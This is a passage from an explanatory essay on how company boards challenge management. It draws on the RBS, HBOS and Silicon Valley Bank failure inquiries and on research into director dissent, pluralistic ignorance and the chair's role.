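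In his discussion of the risk committee, outside the formal recommendations, Walker also suggested that a bank should delay or abandon any new product that leaves the committee or the board "uncomprehending or undecided". Directors who do not understand a proposal often feel that they must find a specific fault before they can object. Under Walker's rule, the executives have to make the board understand the product, and confusion is reason enough to say no. The rule only helps directors who know they are confused, not those who wrongly think they understand.

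### Four steps to stopping a bad decision

The three views are easier to compare when stopping a bad decision is broken into four steps. The relevant information has to reach the board, a director has to recognise the flaw, that director has to raise it, and the board has to act. The chance of stopping the decision is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers below are invented.

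| | Information arrives | Flaw recognised | Flaw raised | Board acts | Decision stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board with little knowledge | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 15% |
| The same board, recognition doubled | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The same board, always speaks up | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 17% |
| Timid board | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 15% |
| The same board, speaks up twice as often | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 30% |
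| The same board, always recognises the flaw | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 17% |

The two boards stop bad decisions equally often but need opposite remedies. Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles the chance that a board stops a bad decision, but only a probability of 0.5 or less can double. A company therefore gains most by working on its weakest step, unless that step is much harder or more expensive to improve than the others.

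In this example, even if information always reached the board and the board always acted, either board would stop only 27% of bad decisions. But if information reached the board only 30% of the time and the other steps went well, the third view would be right and new directors would make little difference.

On real boards, the steps affect each other. Walker observed that ignorance makes directors less confident, so directors who learn more may also speak more. Suppose a board recognises 30% of flaws and raises half of those. With the other two steps as before, it stops about 8% of bad decisions. If training doubles recognition to 60% and the added confidence raises the chance of speaking to 70%, the board stops about 24%, nearly three times as many.

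More challenge from directors can also weaken oversight if the chief executive responds by telling them less, as Adams and Ferreira argue. For example, if the directors with little knowledge start to raise every flaw they see, and information then arrives 70% of the time instead of 80%, the chance of stopping a bad decision falls slightly, from 15.1% to 14.7%.

The illustration also doesn't show that the steps require different numbers of directors. A single director can recognise and raise a flaw, but rejecting a proposal normally takes a majority. A company might therefore need only a few experts, provided that the rest of the board can follow the argument and is willing to vote on it. The calculation also ignores good proposals that the board wrongly stops, so a board that rejected everything would score 100% even though it would soon ruin the company.

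### What the three views dispute

Supporters of all three views could accept the four steps and still disagree about which is usually weakest, and how easily a company can improve it. Their main disputes are these:

- Why do directors stay quiet? They may fear how colleagues will treat them if they dissent, may not understand the proposal, or may have seen nothing in the papers to object to. All three look the same in the minutes.
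- What can a company supply after it has appointed a director? People who put behaviour first think directors can learn the business or borrow expertise, while people who put knowledge first doubt that a novice will know when to ask for help. Whether directors can learn courage is just as uncertain.
- Do experts make a board more critical? They can spot flaws that others miss, but they may share the managers' blind spots, and other directors may defer to them.
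- Does tougher questioning cost the board information? Adams and Ferreira's model says it can, and Higgs's researchers found that well-informed questions make executives more open. Both could be true if executives resent some kinds of challenge and value others.
- Can directors use the powers they have? If they can, the company should concentrate on finding people who will use them well. If they cannot, it needs to change who controls the information, who can dismiss whom, and what happens to a proposal when the board is unsure.

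## What bank failures show about knowledge and challenge

Official inquiries into failed banks provide a rough test of the three views, because investigators could read the board papers and question the directors. Two of the fullest inquiries cover British banks that collapsed within days of each other in October 2008.

### RBS: an experienced board that agreed

The British government put £45.5 billion of share capital into the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) to save it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had supervised the bank, so its report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), is partly an account of the FSA's own mistakes.

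On paper, RBS's board "looked adequately strong". For most of the period it had 17 members, who had relevant experience and successful careers in other fields. The chairman let everyone speak, and non-executives told the FSA that they had been willing and able to challenge the executives. But when asked which executive proposals the board had substantially changed, they gave few clear examples. The main ones were changes to the size of a 2005 investment in Bank of China and cuts to some bonuses.

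The purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 is the best-documented decision. RBS led a group of three banks that paid €71.1 billion, then the largest bank takeover in the world. RBS's share of the price equalled about 61% of its main loss-absorbing capital. Because ABN AMRO preferred a rival offer from Barclays, it gave RBS only two lever arch folders and a CD of confidential information, apart from material on its American bank, LaSalle.

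The directors knew how little information they had. The full board discussed the takeover seven times between March and September 2007, and a committee that every director could attend discussed it 12 times. The directors were unanimous at every stage. One of them later said there had been an element of "group-think", and that as far as he knew no director had ever said they were worried about the deal.

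RBS's directors had good opportunities to stop pursuing ABN AMRO. In March the executives told the board that this was not a "must do" deal and that it would be harder to carry out than earlier takeovers. The main attraction then was LaSalle, but ABN AMRO sold it to Bank of America, and in July the directors approved a bid for what was left. The total price stayed the same, but the cash RBS itself had to find rose from €12.3 billion to €22 billion. RBS planned to borrow the difference until the money from the LaSalle sale arrived.

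More knowledge might not have changed the minds of RBS's directors. RBS's finance chief, Guy Whittaker, said its risk teams had probably not seen the details of ABN AMRO's structured credit (securities built from bundles of loans). But RBS owned similar assets and was not worried about them, so the details might not have alarmed anyone. The FSA asked whether the board had too few members with deep experience of banking and trading, but thought it "far from certain" that having more would have led to more challenge, because many banks and industry experts shared RBS's assumptions.

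That argument works better for RBS's own trading than for its takeover of ABN AMRO. A director did not need to understand structured credit to see that nobody had properly examined what RBS was buying. The FSA concluded that the board's decision-making on the takeover was defective even given what people knew at the time, and that critics could reasonably call the bid a gamble. Past success seems to have mattered more than ignorance. RBS had bought NatWest in 2000 without examining its books, and most of the surprises were pleasant. Johnny Cameron, who ran RBS's investment bank, said this had "lulled us into a sense of complacency".

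It is less clear whether directors were afraid of the chief executive, Sir Fred Goodwin. In 2009 the FSA wrote to everyone who had been a non-executive in 2007 and 2008, asking whether executives had bullied them or led them to think they would lose their seats if they asked probing questions. The replies did not support press reports of intimidation. However, some interviewees said Goodwin's grasp of detail made it hard to raise a general concern without specific facts. A director with a sound but vague worry could therefore lose the argument without being bullied.

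Directors had given RBS's internal auditors a different account in July 2008. The head of internal audit told the chairman about the "depth of feeling" among board members over their ability to challenge and influence decisions. The directors thought executives too often reported only good news and presented decisions as already settled, and said that other boards they sat on were better. Both accounts served the directors' interests. By July 2008 RBS was reporting large losses, which gave them a reason to blame the executives. A year later they had a reason to say they had been free to do their job, because they were answering a regulator that could punish them.

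### HBOS: a board that knew little about banking

Halifax and the Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which mostly made ordinary loans to households and companies. It asked the Bank of England for emergency loans on 1 October 2008. Both official inquiries into its failure blamed a lack of banking knowledge, but they focused on different people.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, was the first to report on the failure of HBOS. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management and the Board"* (2013) reproduces its conclusions. The commission found that the top managers had too little banking expertise and could not understand some of the risks the bank was taking. It called the board a model of "the triumph of process over purpose".

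The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, also concluded in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) that the board, though capable, lacked experience and knowledge of banking. The chairman, Lord Stevenson, had run a management consultancy. Of the 11 other non-executives who served from 2005 onwards, only John Mack had helped to run a bank, and he joined in May 2007. Sir Ron Garrick, a successful industrialist who chaired the committee overseeing risk in corporate lending, said he knew banking "only in terms of companies borrowing and arranging overdraft facilities".

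Sir Charles Dunstone, who chaired the equivalent committee for retail banking, told the parliamentary commission that he relied on common sense and business experience. He agreed that someone else on the board would have to judge whether the risk controls were adequate, but HBOS had few directors who could make that judgment. Its first chief executive was an actuary, and his successor had come to Halifax from the supermarket chain Asda.

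The FCA and PRA report that from 2006 to 2008 Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, repeatedly told the board that his division's loans were low-risk and of good quality. Over the same period the board received a growing list of very large loans to companies with weak credit ratings. The regulators found no evidence that anyone asked Cummings to explain the contradiction. The parliamentary commission estimated that from 2008 to 2011 the division lost about £25 billion on its loans, or 20% of everything it had lent.

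This is strong evidence for the knowledge view, because the board had the information but apparently did not recognise the flaw. Mack's short time on the board also supports that view. He recalled telling the chairman and the chief executive that, whatever the regulator's rules allowed, he was concerned about HBOS's liquidity (its ability to find cash when it needed it). The chair of the audit committee said it would have been very helpful to have had Mack on the board throughout. But both men were speaking after the bank had failed, and HBOS already depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets by the time Mack arrived.

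HBOS also had bankers on its board, but they did not prevent the losses. Three of its executive directors had long careers in corporate banking at the Bank of Scotland and then HBOS, where they made loans rather than controlled risk. They ran the corporate and international divisions, where most of the losses occurred. Mack had been treasurer of Bank of America, a job that included finding cash. A board that only counted its bankers would have missed this difference in experience.

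The way the HBOS board worked made things worse. It usually met for two or three hours to discuss nine to 16 items. Directors often settled a matter one-to-one beforehand, and if they could not agree, it came off the agenda. A director with doubts might therefore never learn that a colleague shared them. The UK's governance guidance now encourages executives to involve directors early, but HBOS shows that this can go wrong if the early conversations replace debate in the boardroom.

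Directors disagreed about whether they had challenged enough. Garrick called the board "by far and away the best board I ever sat on". Jo Dawson, an executive, said there would have been more discussion if Stevenson had not summed up his own view before inviting questions. Another executive, Benny Higgins, saw an "unwillingness to create dissonance". The FCA and PRA accept that the direct evidence is mixed. They rely mainly on the circumstantial evidence of many warnings to the board and little recorded response.

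HBOS's board received a lot of information, but its quality was poor. The investor relations team, whose job was to present the bank to shareholders, coordinated the main monthly report, which was about 100 pages long. Important messages were in red, but there was often so much red that readers could not tell which ones mattered.

The regulators thought more expertise would have helped HBOS but doubted that it would have helped RBS. Both conclusions may be right, although they seem to conflict. HBOS's non-executives had almost no banking knowledge, so even one experienced lender could have asked new questions. RBS's board had more experience, and specialists elsewhere made many of the same mistakes. But RBS lost more on loans than on credit trading from 2007 to 2010 (£32.5 billion compared with £17.7 billion), so an expert in ordinary lending might have helped there too.

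### Silicon Valley Bank: a risk that disappeared from the model

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly, and they took out more than $40 billion in a single day.

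In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers first, and then its own supervisors. The bank had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 managers changed the assumptions in the model that measured this risk, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank if rates kept rising. For much of that year the bank had no chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve concluded that managers had not given the full board adequate information about risk, and that the board had not held them accountable.

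This case fits the information and power view best of the three. Introductory finance courses teach that bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so the board did not need rare expertise to understand the danger. But a director who heard only that the bank was back within its limits would have had little reason to worry. A more expert director might have asked whether the bank had changed its bonds or only its model.

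The directors also set senior managers' pay poorly, tying it to short-term earnings and share returns with no measure of risk. A board can correct this without understanding every trade. RBS's board had made a similar choice, basing the chief executive's bonus mainly on profit, earnings per share and return on equity.

### What happens across many banks

Three failures are too few to show how often expertise helps. Researchers have compared the backgrounds of directors at many banks with how those banks fared in the 2007–08 crisis. Hau and Thum studied German banks in *Subprime crisis and board (in-)competence* (2009), and Fernandes and Fich studied American banks in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?* (2009). Minton and colleagues, whose early results on financial expertise and share returns are discussed above, published their final version in 2014. Erkens, Hung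 and Matos examined directors' formal independence in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (2012).

| Study | Banks | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hau and Thum | The 29 largest German banks, with 592 supervisory board members | Directors' finance and management background, from their biographies | Less competent boards went with larger losses |
| Fernandes and Fich | US banks | Outside directors' financial experience | More experience went with better performance in the crisis |
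| Minton and colleagues | US bank holding companies | Financial expertise among independent directors | More expertise went with more risk before the crisis and worse performance during it |
| Erkens and colleagues | 296 financial companies in 30 countries | Formal independence of the board | More independent boards went with worse share returns |

Part of the conflict probably comes from how much expertise the boards had to start with. Hau and Thum found that directors of Germany's state-owned banks had much less financial experience than those of private banks. In *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (2010), Cuñat and Garicano reported that loans from Spain's savings banks, many of which had close ties to regional politicians, performed worse where the chairman had no banking experience. Adding a banker to a board of politicians may help a great deal, but adding one to a board that already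 has five may only make its members more alike. This would fit Almandoz and Tilcsik's finding that banks dominated by experts were more likely to fail in uncertain conditions.

The German result has another possible explanation. State guarantees had let the public banks borrow cheaply until 2005, and some of them put the money into American mortgage securities because they had few good places to lend it at home. Politicians sat on the boards of the same banks. It is hard to tell from 29 banks how much of the damage came from the directors' inexperience and how much from the banks' funding and purpose.

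Minton and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that knowledge matters most, but it does not show that the experts were incompetent. Before the crisis, banks with more expert directors took more risk and performed slightly better. The experts may have understood the risks and approved of them, because shareholders gain when a risky bank does well and lose only what they invested when it fails. Knowledge helps a director judge a risk, but it does not determine how much risk the director will want, and an expert who believes a bank is too cautious will challenge its managers to take more.

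As in Almandoz and Tilcsik's study, the explanation may be that banks with risky plans recruited experts to carry them out. Minton and colleagues tested one version of this, in which a powerful chief executive picks experts who will approve whatever the executive proposes. They found it did not explain their results, but other versions remain possible.

Fernandes and Fich reached the opposite conclusion about banks in the same country. The difference may come partly from which banks each team included and which jobs it counted as financial experience. A former insurance executive, a retired branch banker and a finance professor may all count as experts, though they would notice different things. Under most such definitions, the HBOS executives who made the bad loans would have scored as well as Mack.

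Which outcome a study measures also matters. Erkens and colleagues found that companies with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis. This hurt existing shareholders by reducing their share of the company, but it protected the company's lenders. A supervisor might therefore welcome the behaviour that counts against independent boards in a study of share returns. Hau and Thum looked instead at the banks' losses, which are closer to what worries the public.

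Other studies give some support to the information and power view. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that American banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Most of the usual measures of governance, including board independence, either had no clear link to performance or were linked to worse performance. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

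These results fit Walker's proposals for the chief risk officer better than his preference for experienced directors. But they don't prove that the reporting line caused the difference, because a cautious bank is more likely both to give its risk officer a strong position and to avoid bad loans.

### Hindsight and the missing survivors

Investigators judge a failed bank's decisions with hindsight, and the FSA acknowledged that many of RBS's decisions looked poor only in retrospect. It also reached two different verdicts on RBS's takeover of ABN AMRO, depending on the standard it applied. Its enforcement lawyers asked whether the decision was so unreasonable that a tribunal would punish it, and concluded that they could not win such a case, partly because buyers in contested takeovers normally got little information. The FSA's main account asked whether the board had weighed the risks as a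 bank should, and concluded that it had not. The second question is more useful for judging challenge, but hindsight can more easily influence the answer.

Before the crisis, a director who objected would have seemed wrong for years. People had called RBS's purchase of NatWest a masterstroke, and the bank announced a record operating profit of £10.3 billion for 2007. Stock market analysts were positive about HBOS until at least early 2007. The directors who stayed quiet may have been timid or ignorant, but some may have concluded from the results that the executives knew what they were doing.

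The records are not enough to settle this. RBS's minutes mostly record decisions rather than the arguments behind them, and much of the discussion took place at dinners before the meetings. The FSA warned that hindsight may colour directors' memories. It recommended that minutes include the main points of debate and challenge. This would help future investigators but would also encourage directors to speak for the record.

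A bigger problem is that nobody has published a comparable account of the boards that survived. Suppose four of ten banks fail in a crisis. Investigators find that three of the four failed boards had settled important matters before meeting, and they blame this habit for the failures. If five of the six surviving boards did the same, the habit was more common among the survivors (83%) than among the failed boards (75%). An inquiry that examines only failed banks can't rule this out.

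The FSA noted that RBS resembled other large banks in how it designed its chief executive's bonus, left risk to its audit committee and paid takeover advisers mainly if the deal succeeded. If the banks that survived also followed these practices, the practices alone cannot explain why RBS failed and the others did not, though they may still be bad practices.

The evidence is stronger when an inquiry can show that a board received a specific warning and did not act on it. HBOS's directors had the list of risky loans, and RBS's directors knew they had not seen ABN AMRO's books. One can fault both boards without knowing what happened at other banks, although it is uncertain whether better questions would have saved either bank.

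### Did the way people ran the banks explain the difference?

Walker infers that only the way the banks were run could fully explain why some did so much worse than others. In the preface to *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, he adds that boards are responsible for how banks are run, which makes the explanation a matter of governance. But he says there that he does not aim to assess the relative importance of the many causes of the crisis.

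The argument is partly true by definition. If running a bank includes choosing its loans, funding and takeovers, then nearly everything that distinguished RBS from its competitors counts as how people ran it. But this does not show that a lack of challenge in the boardroom caused the failure. A board could debate a risky strategy thoroughly and still adopt it, and a passive board could happen to have a cautious chief executive.

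Funding is one rival explanation. RBS relied more than most large British banks on loans it had to renew every day. The FSA estimated that in August 2008 RBS held only 18% to 32% of the easily sold assets that later international rules would have required. The bank was also short of capital. Under the stricter definition regulators adopted after the crisis, its main capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2%, compared with a later minimum of 4.5% and a target of 9.5% for the largest banks.

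Boards approve these funding choices, so the role of funding does not contradict Walker. But it does weaken the inference that banks with very different outcomes had very different management. When lenders panic, they withdraw first from the banks that look weakest, so a bank only slightly weaker than its competitors can collapse while they survive. Two banks with boards of nearly the same quality might therefore have ended up very differently.

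This argument applies less to HBOS. The parliamentary commission estimated that losses in three of the bank's divisions would have made it insolvent even if it had never had trouble borrowing. Its loans also did much worse than those of similar banks, and the UK Parliament's summary describes lending that would have been bad in any market. Walker's emphasis on how people ran the bank looks right for HBOS, though the inquiries faulted its leaders' knowledge as much as their behaviour.

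Luck also mattered, most clearly in the bidding for ABN AMRO. Barclays wanted to buy it too, and its talks with ABN AMRO prompted RBS to consider a bid seriously. RBS's directors took comfort from Barclays' persistence, as if a rival's interest were evidence that the target was sound. Barclays avoided the purchase because RBS and its partners offered more, not because its board decided against it. Barclays might have coped better with owning ABN AMRO, since it planned to pay more of the price in its own shares and borrow less. Still, someone comparing the two banks in 2009 could easily have given Barclays' directors credit for avoiding a deal they had tried to make.

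Research on larger groups of banks suggests that more than luck affected how they did. In *This Time Is the Same* (2012), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz compared American banks' performance in the financial crisis of 1998 and the one that began in 2007. Banks that did badly in the first tended to do badly in the second. If the results had been mostly luck, performance in one crisis should have had little connection to performance in the other. Having the same chief executive in both crises did not explain the pattern. The banks that did badly both times tended to have grown faster, borrowed more and relied more on short-term market funding.

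Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, found that large banks that did better in the crisis had borrowed less relative to their capital and had earned lower share returns just before it. Banks whose boards scored well on standard measures of shareholder-friendly governance did worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks failed because their boards served shareholders badly. It does not test Walker's view directly, because the standard measures are a poor guide to whether directors ask good questions.

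The FSA's findings on RBS are not a fully independent check on Walker's view either. UK Parliament's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011) records that Walker was one of two specialist advisers to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on the FSA's report. The FSA's distinction between formal process and real debate also closely resembles his. The evidence about ABN AMRO does not depend on his interpretation, since the unanimous votes and the two folders are matters of record.

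It seems most likely that business model and funding explain much of why some banks failed, and that boards mattered mainly through the strategies they accepted. If so, the useful time to challenge RBS's dependence on short-term borrowing or HBOS's rapid growth was well before 2007. The FSA thought the factors that made RBS's failure almost inevitable were in place by early autumn that year. By then, even a brave and expert director could have done little except argue for raising more capital. Earlier, the same director would have had to question a strategy that was still producing record profits, and would have had much weaker evidence that anything was wrong.

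## When directors speak up and whether dissent helps

The inquiries into RBS and HBOS relied heavily on thin minutes and on what directors remembered after the banks failed. A few researchers have had better evidence about ordinary boards, from detailed minutes, disclosed votes and film. Their work shows how often directors oppose management and gives some idea of what stops them.

### How often boards oppose the chief executive

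In a survey by the accountancy firm PwC, only 18% of directors said a fellow board member was reluctant to challenge management, and another 18% said a colleague overstepped the boundaries of the role (Fortune, 2021). Opinion surveys are weak evidence of whether directors speak up, however, because someone whose whole board goes along with the chief executive may not notice anything wrong.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, used minutes instead. They obtained a full year of uncensored minutes, from between 2007 and 2009, from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government owned all or about half of the shares. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, run to 4,758 pages and record what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv read them all and noted whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal, whether directors asked for more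 information, and whether they took an initiative of their own, such as rewriting part of a plan. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach published the final version in 2013. These are the averages across companies in the 2011 version:

| What the board did | How often |
|---|---|
| Rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or partly | 2.5% of decisions |
| Split its vote | 3.3% of decisions |
| Had two or more options to choose from | 1% of decisions |
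| Asked for further information or an update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |

Boards hardly ever voted the chief executive down, and fewer than half of the rejections were outright. But in 63% of meetings, directors rejected something, asked for more information or took an initiative. This figure is much higher than those in the table because meetings covered about six items on average, which gave directors several chances to act.

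Less encouragingly, boards rejected 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits but only 1% of those on business issues. One board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car, compared its rules with those of other companies and wrote a new policy. When a company in the sample lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the replacement and then told the board. The directors voted two meetings later, and only on the legal papers.

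Directors may have pressed harder on personnel matters because they understood them, which would fit the knowledge view, or because a dispute about cars is unlikely to offend a chief executive. The minutes do not show which explanation is right.

Walker thought that large boards tend to isolate a lone questioner. In the Israeli minutes, each additional director at a meeting raised the likelihood of disagreement with the chief executive by about 20%, and of a split vote by 28%. Some of this increase is to be expected, because each added director is another possible dissenter. But it is some evidence against the idea that larger boards always have less dissent.

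These companies were unusual in that ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and reappointment did not depend on how the directors or the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active, but noted that earlier interviews with directors of large American companies had found much the same reluctance to confront the chief executive.

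### What a vote leaves out

On two of the Israeli boards, directors thought the proposed annual budget was much too large. The first board told the chief executive to draw up a smaller one, which the researchers counted as disagreement. When the second board challenged the budget, its chief executive said that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence. The directors gave way and approved the original budget, so the researchers counted this as agreement.

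The minutes record many arguments before votes, and directors who lost them often voted with the majority anyway. Even the most drastic challenge, removing the chief executive, could be invisible from outside. Four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive during the year or had begun to, and at least two of the departures looked voluntary although the board had forced them. In one case, the operating figures had become so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. Several directors privately made clear that the board wanted a change, the chief executive found a good job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked the departing executive for a significant contribution.

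Directors also raise much of their challenge before the meeting. A director quoted in Corporate Board Member's *Breaking The Echo Chamber* takes some doubts to the chief executive, who usually explains the thinking, which saves the board an "unnecessary debate". Another contributor worries that such conversations keep the full board from having discussions it should have, as happened at HBOS.

Suppose a chief executive has 100 ideas in a year, and drops ten and changes 15 after talking to directors. The board then votes down two of the remaining 90. The directors have affected 27 of the 100 ideas, but the board's rejection rate is 2.2%. A frightened board that opposed only two minor proposals could have the same voting record. A low rate of dissent is therefore poor evidence either that a board is weak or that it is settling its differences sensibly in private.

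### Dissent on the public record

Since 2004, China's securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose directors' dissent, which offers an unusual chance to see who dissents and when. Ma and Khanna, in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, found that independent directors usually gave mild, subjective reasons for dissenting and rarely criticised management openly.

The timing of dissent suggests why directors normally keep quiet. The journal version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* shows that directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left the board, and in the 60 days before a chair's departure. It attributes this to the end of an exchange of favours, in which a director repays an appointment with support. The pattern suggests that dissent depends on more than a director's fixed level of courage. However, chairs may also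 leave because a company is in trouble, which gives directors more to object to.

Dissent also varies with the individual director. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, studied votes from 2004 to 2012 and found that directors with more reason to care about their careers, judging by their age and the value of their reputation, were more likely to dissent. It compared directors and proposals within the same board, so differences between companies cannot explain the results. Such a director may object out of self-interest rather than bravery, because a scandal would hurt their chances of future board seats, and might keep quiet if silence were better for their career.

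Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters went on to hold more directorships and faced a lower risk of sanctions from regulators. Companies' governance and transparency also improved, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to what they learned from the dissent. In Britain, where minutes are private, a director's objection cannot prompt such reactions unless it becomes public some other way.

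### Doubts that everyone shares

Directors can also stay silent because each doubter takes the others' silence for agreement. Walker calls this the "illusion of unanimity", and it is much the same as what psychologists call "pluralistic ignorance".

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized public companies. When a company was performing badly, directors tended to keep their doubts about its strategy to themselves if nobody else was expressing any, and their silence made the others even less likely to speak up. The company then persisted with the failing strategy.

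The magazine illustrates this with a small public health group in Denver that wanted to make needle exchange legal. When the city council refused, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. Mary Seawell, the vice president, thought she was the only one who objected, and the board spent months discussing how to carry out the plan. When she finally spoke, several others immediately agreed. But by then the disagreement was bitter, and it began the group's decline.

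The first director to object can change a board's decision. Suppose six of a board's eight non-executives doubt a plan, but each will say so only after hearing one other person object. Nobody speaks, and the plan passes. If one of the six were willing to speak first, the other five would follow, and the board would have a majority against the plan. Making the other five a little bolder instead might have had no effect. A board may therefore need only one or two people who are unusually willing to challenge, provided that others share their doubts.

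Westphal and Bednar also found that pluralistic ignorance was most likely where directors had few friends on the board and differed in sex, education and career. This fits poorly with the usual account of groupthink, in which close-knit groups are most at risk. It also raises a problem for governance codes, which encourage boards to appoint people with different backgrounds and no ties to one another. Directors on a diverse board may well have more doubts, but they may be less willing to share them until they know each other better.

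Friendships among non-executives differ from friendships with the chief executive, which earlier research linked to fraud and weaker discipline. Two non-executives who have dinner together may find out that they are worried about the same loan, while a director who has dinner with the chief executive may be reassured about it.

### What dissenters lose

Some fears of speaking up are realistic. In a survey that Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver published in 1989, 49% of directors said they felt inhibited about taking a minority position. One of the main reasons was fear of looking incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers. A director who knows the subject well has less reason to fear this.

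In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) surveyed directors and chief executives at some of the largest American companies to study these penalties. Directors who had taken part in any of four kinds of governance change that gave boards more control over managers experienced more "social distancing", or informal shunning, when they sat on other boards. Those with low or medium status in the corporate elite were affected most. Directors who had recently experienced shunning, directly or indirectly, were less likely to support such changes later.

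The penalty therefore follows a director from one boardroom to another. Penalising a few directors can also deter many others who have never challenged anyone. A company that wants its directors to challenge managers might look for people whose status protects them, but eminent directors have often been chief executives and may sympathise with managers.

Recruitment can have the same effect before a director attends a meeting. According to Emerald Publishing's summary, research by Westphal and Ithai Stern found that the most efficient way to gain board seats was to flatter the directors who controlled appointments and avoid helping to control management's decisions. People inclined to monitor management were unlikely to become prominent among directors.

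This seems to contradict the Chinese finding that dissenters gained seats. Publicity may be one reason for the difference. In China, investors and regulators could see who had objected, and a company that wanted to reassure them had a reason to appoint that person. In the American studies, a director's reputation depended more on what other members of the corporate elite thought. The studies also measured different actions, and voting against a single proposal may offend fewer people than supporting a lasting limit on managers' power.

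### How the chair affects challenge

The best evidence on what happens after a director disagrees with the chief executive comes from Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues (2021), in *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*. They filmed more than 17 hours of board meetings, seven in all, at five Australian financial institutions. The film showed 16 substantial disagreements with the chief executive, lasting more than eight minutes on average. They also interviewed 39 outside directors, four chief executives and a finance chief.

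On a board referred to as Echo, the chair disputed the chief executive's explanation for poor financial results. Directors argued among themselves and asked the chief executive few questions. Two of them visibly withdrew, and after nearly 30 minutes the board had decided nothing. One director described the chair as "a bulldozer" who talked until they got their own way. The way the chair challenged the chief executive left the other directors less able to do so themselves.

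On another board, Bravo, directors objected to the consultant the chief executive wanted to hire for an important strategic decision. All of them took part, both sides listened, and they agreed on a course of action after 24 minutes. Bravo's chair asked individual directors for their opinions, summarised the different views and at first held back their own. Keeping quiet was not enough by itself, however, as disagreements also went badly on a third board, Delta, where directors complained that the chair hardly engaged at all.

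In *The influence of board chairs on director engagement* (2018), Bezemer, Nicholson and Pugliese studied filmed board meetings and found that directors tended to take less part in discussions when the chair was more involved. At HBOS, the chairman often summed up his own view before inviting questions.

Veltrop and his colleagues then tested their explanation with a survey of 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. Directors rated how often they disagreed with the chief executive, how far the chair drew others in, and how safe it felt to speak. The chief executives rated how actively each director monitored them. Directors who disagreed more often were rated as monitoring less actively when the chair did little to involve others. This relationship was weaker when the chair did more to involve them.

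The researchers explain this through psychological safety, the confidence that colleagues will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. The survey supports this explanation only weakly, because the effect through psychological safety could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero (0.01) to twice the central estimate (0.86).

Another problem is that the chief executives rated the monitoring, and one who was tired of being contradicted might have given difficult directors low ratings. The boards had also volunteered for the survey. Directors who monitor well may disagree less because they understand the company better. The filmed meetings show more directly that a chair can make challenge easier or harder, but they cover only five boards, all of which had asked the researchers to review their performance.

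The results are still evidence against treating challenge purely as a personal quality. Veltrop and colleagues suggest, though this is untested, that one outside director on a board where it feels safe to speak could restrain managers more than a whole board of skilled, independent directors where it does not.

### Whether dissent improves decisions

None of this proves that companies with more dissent make better decisions. The most relevant evidence from real companies is about deference rather than dissent. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. Chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when results were poor. Poor results then tended to continue, which may have made the board more likely to dismiss the chief executive. Deference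 therefore seems to have harmed these chief executives, but stubborn ones may also attract flatterers, in which case the flattery would be partly a result of their stubbornness.

Experiments can test whether dissent causes better decisions. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate looked best only when the group combined it all. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement found the right candidate more often, even when everyone's first choice was wrong. Disagreement apparently made people share and examine more of what they knew.

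This resembles a board in one respect, because managers and non-executives also know different things. A dissenter can therefore help without being right. A director who opposes a takeover for a bad reason may still prompt the finance chief to mention a problem nobody had asked about.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

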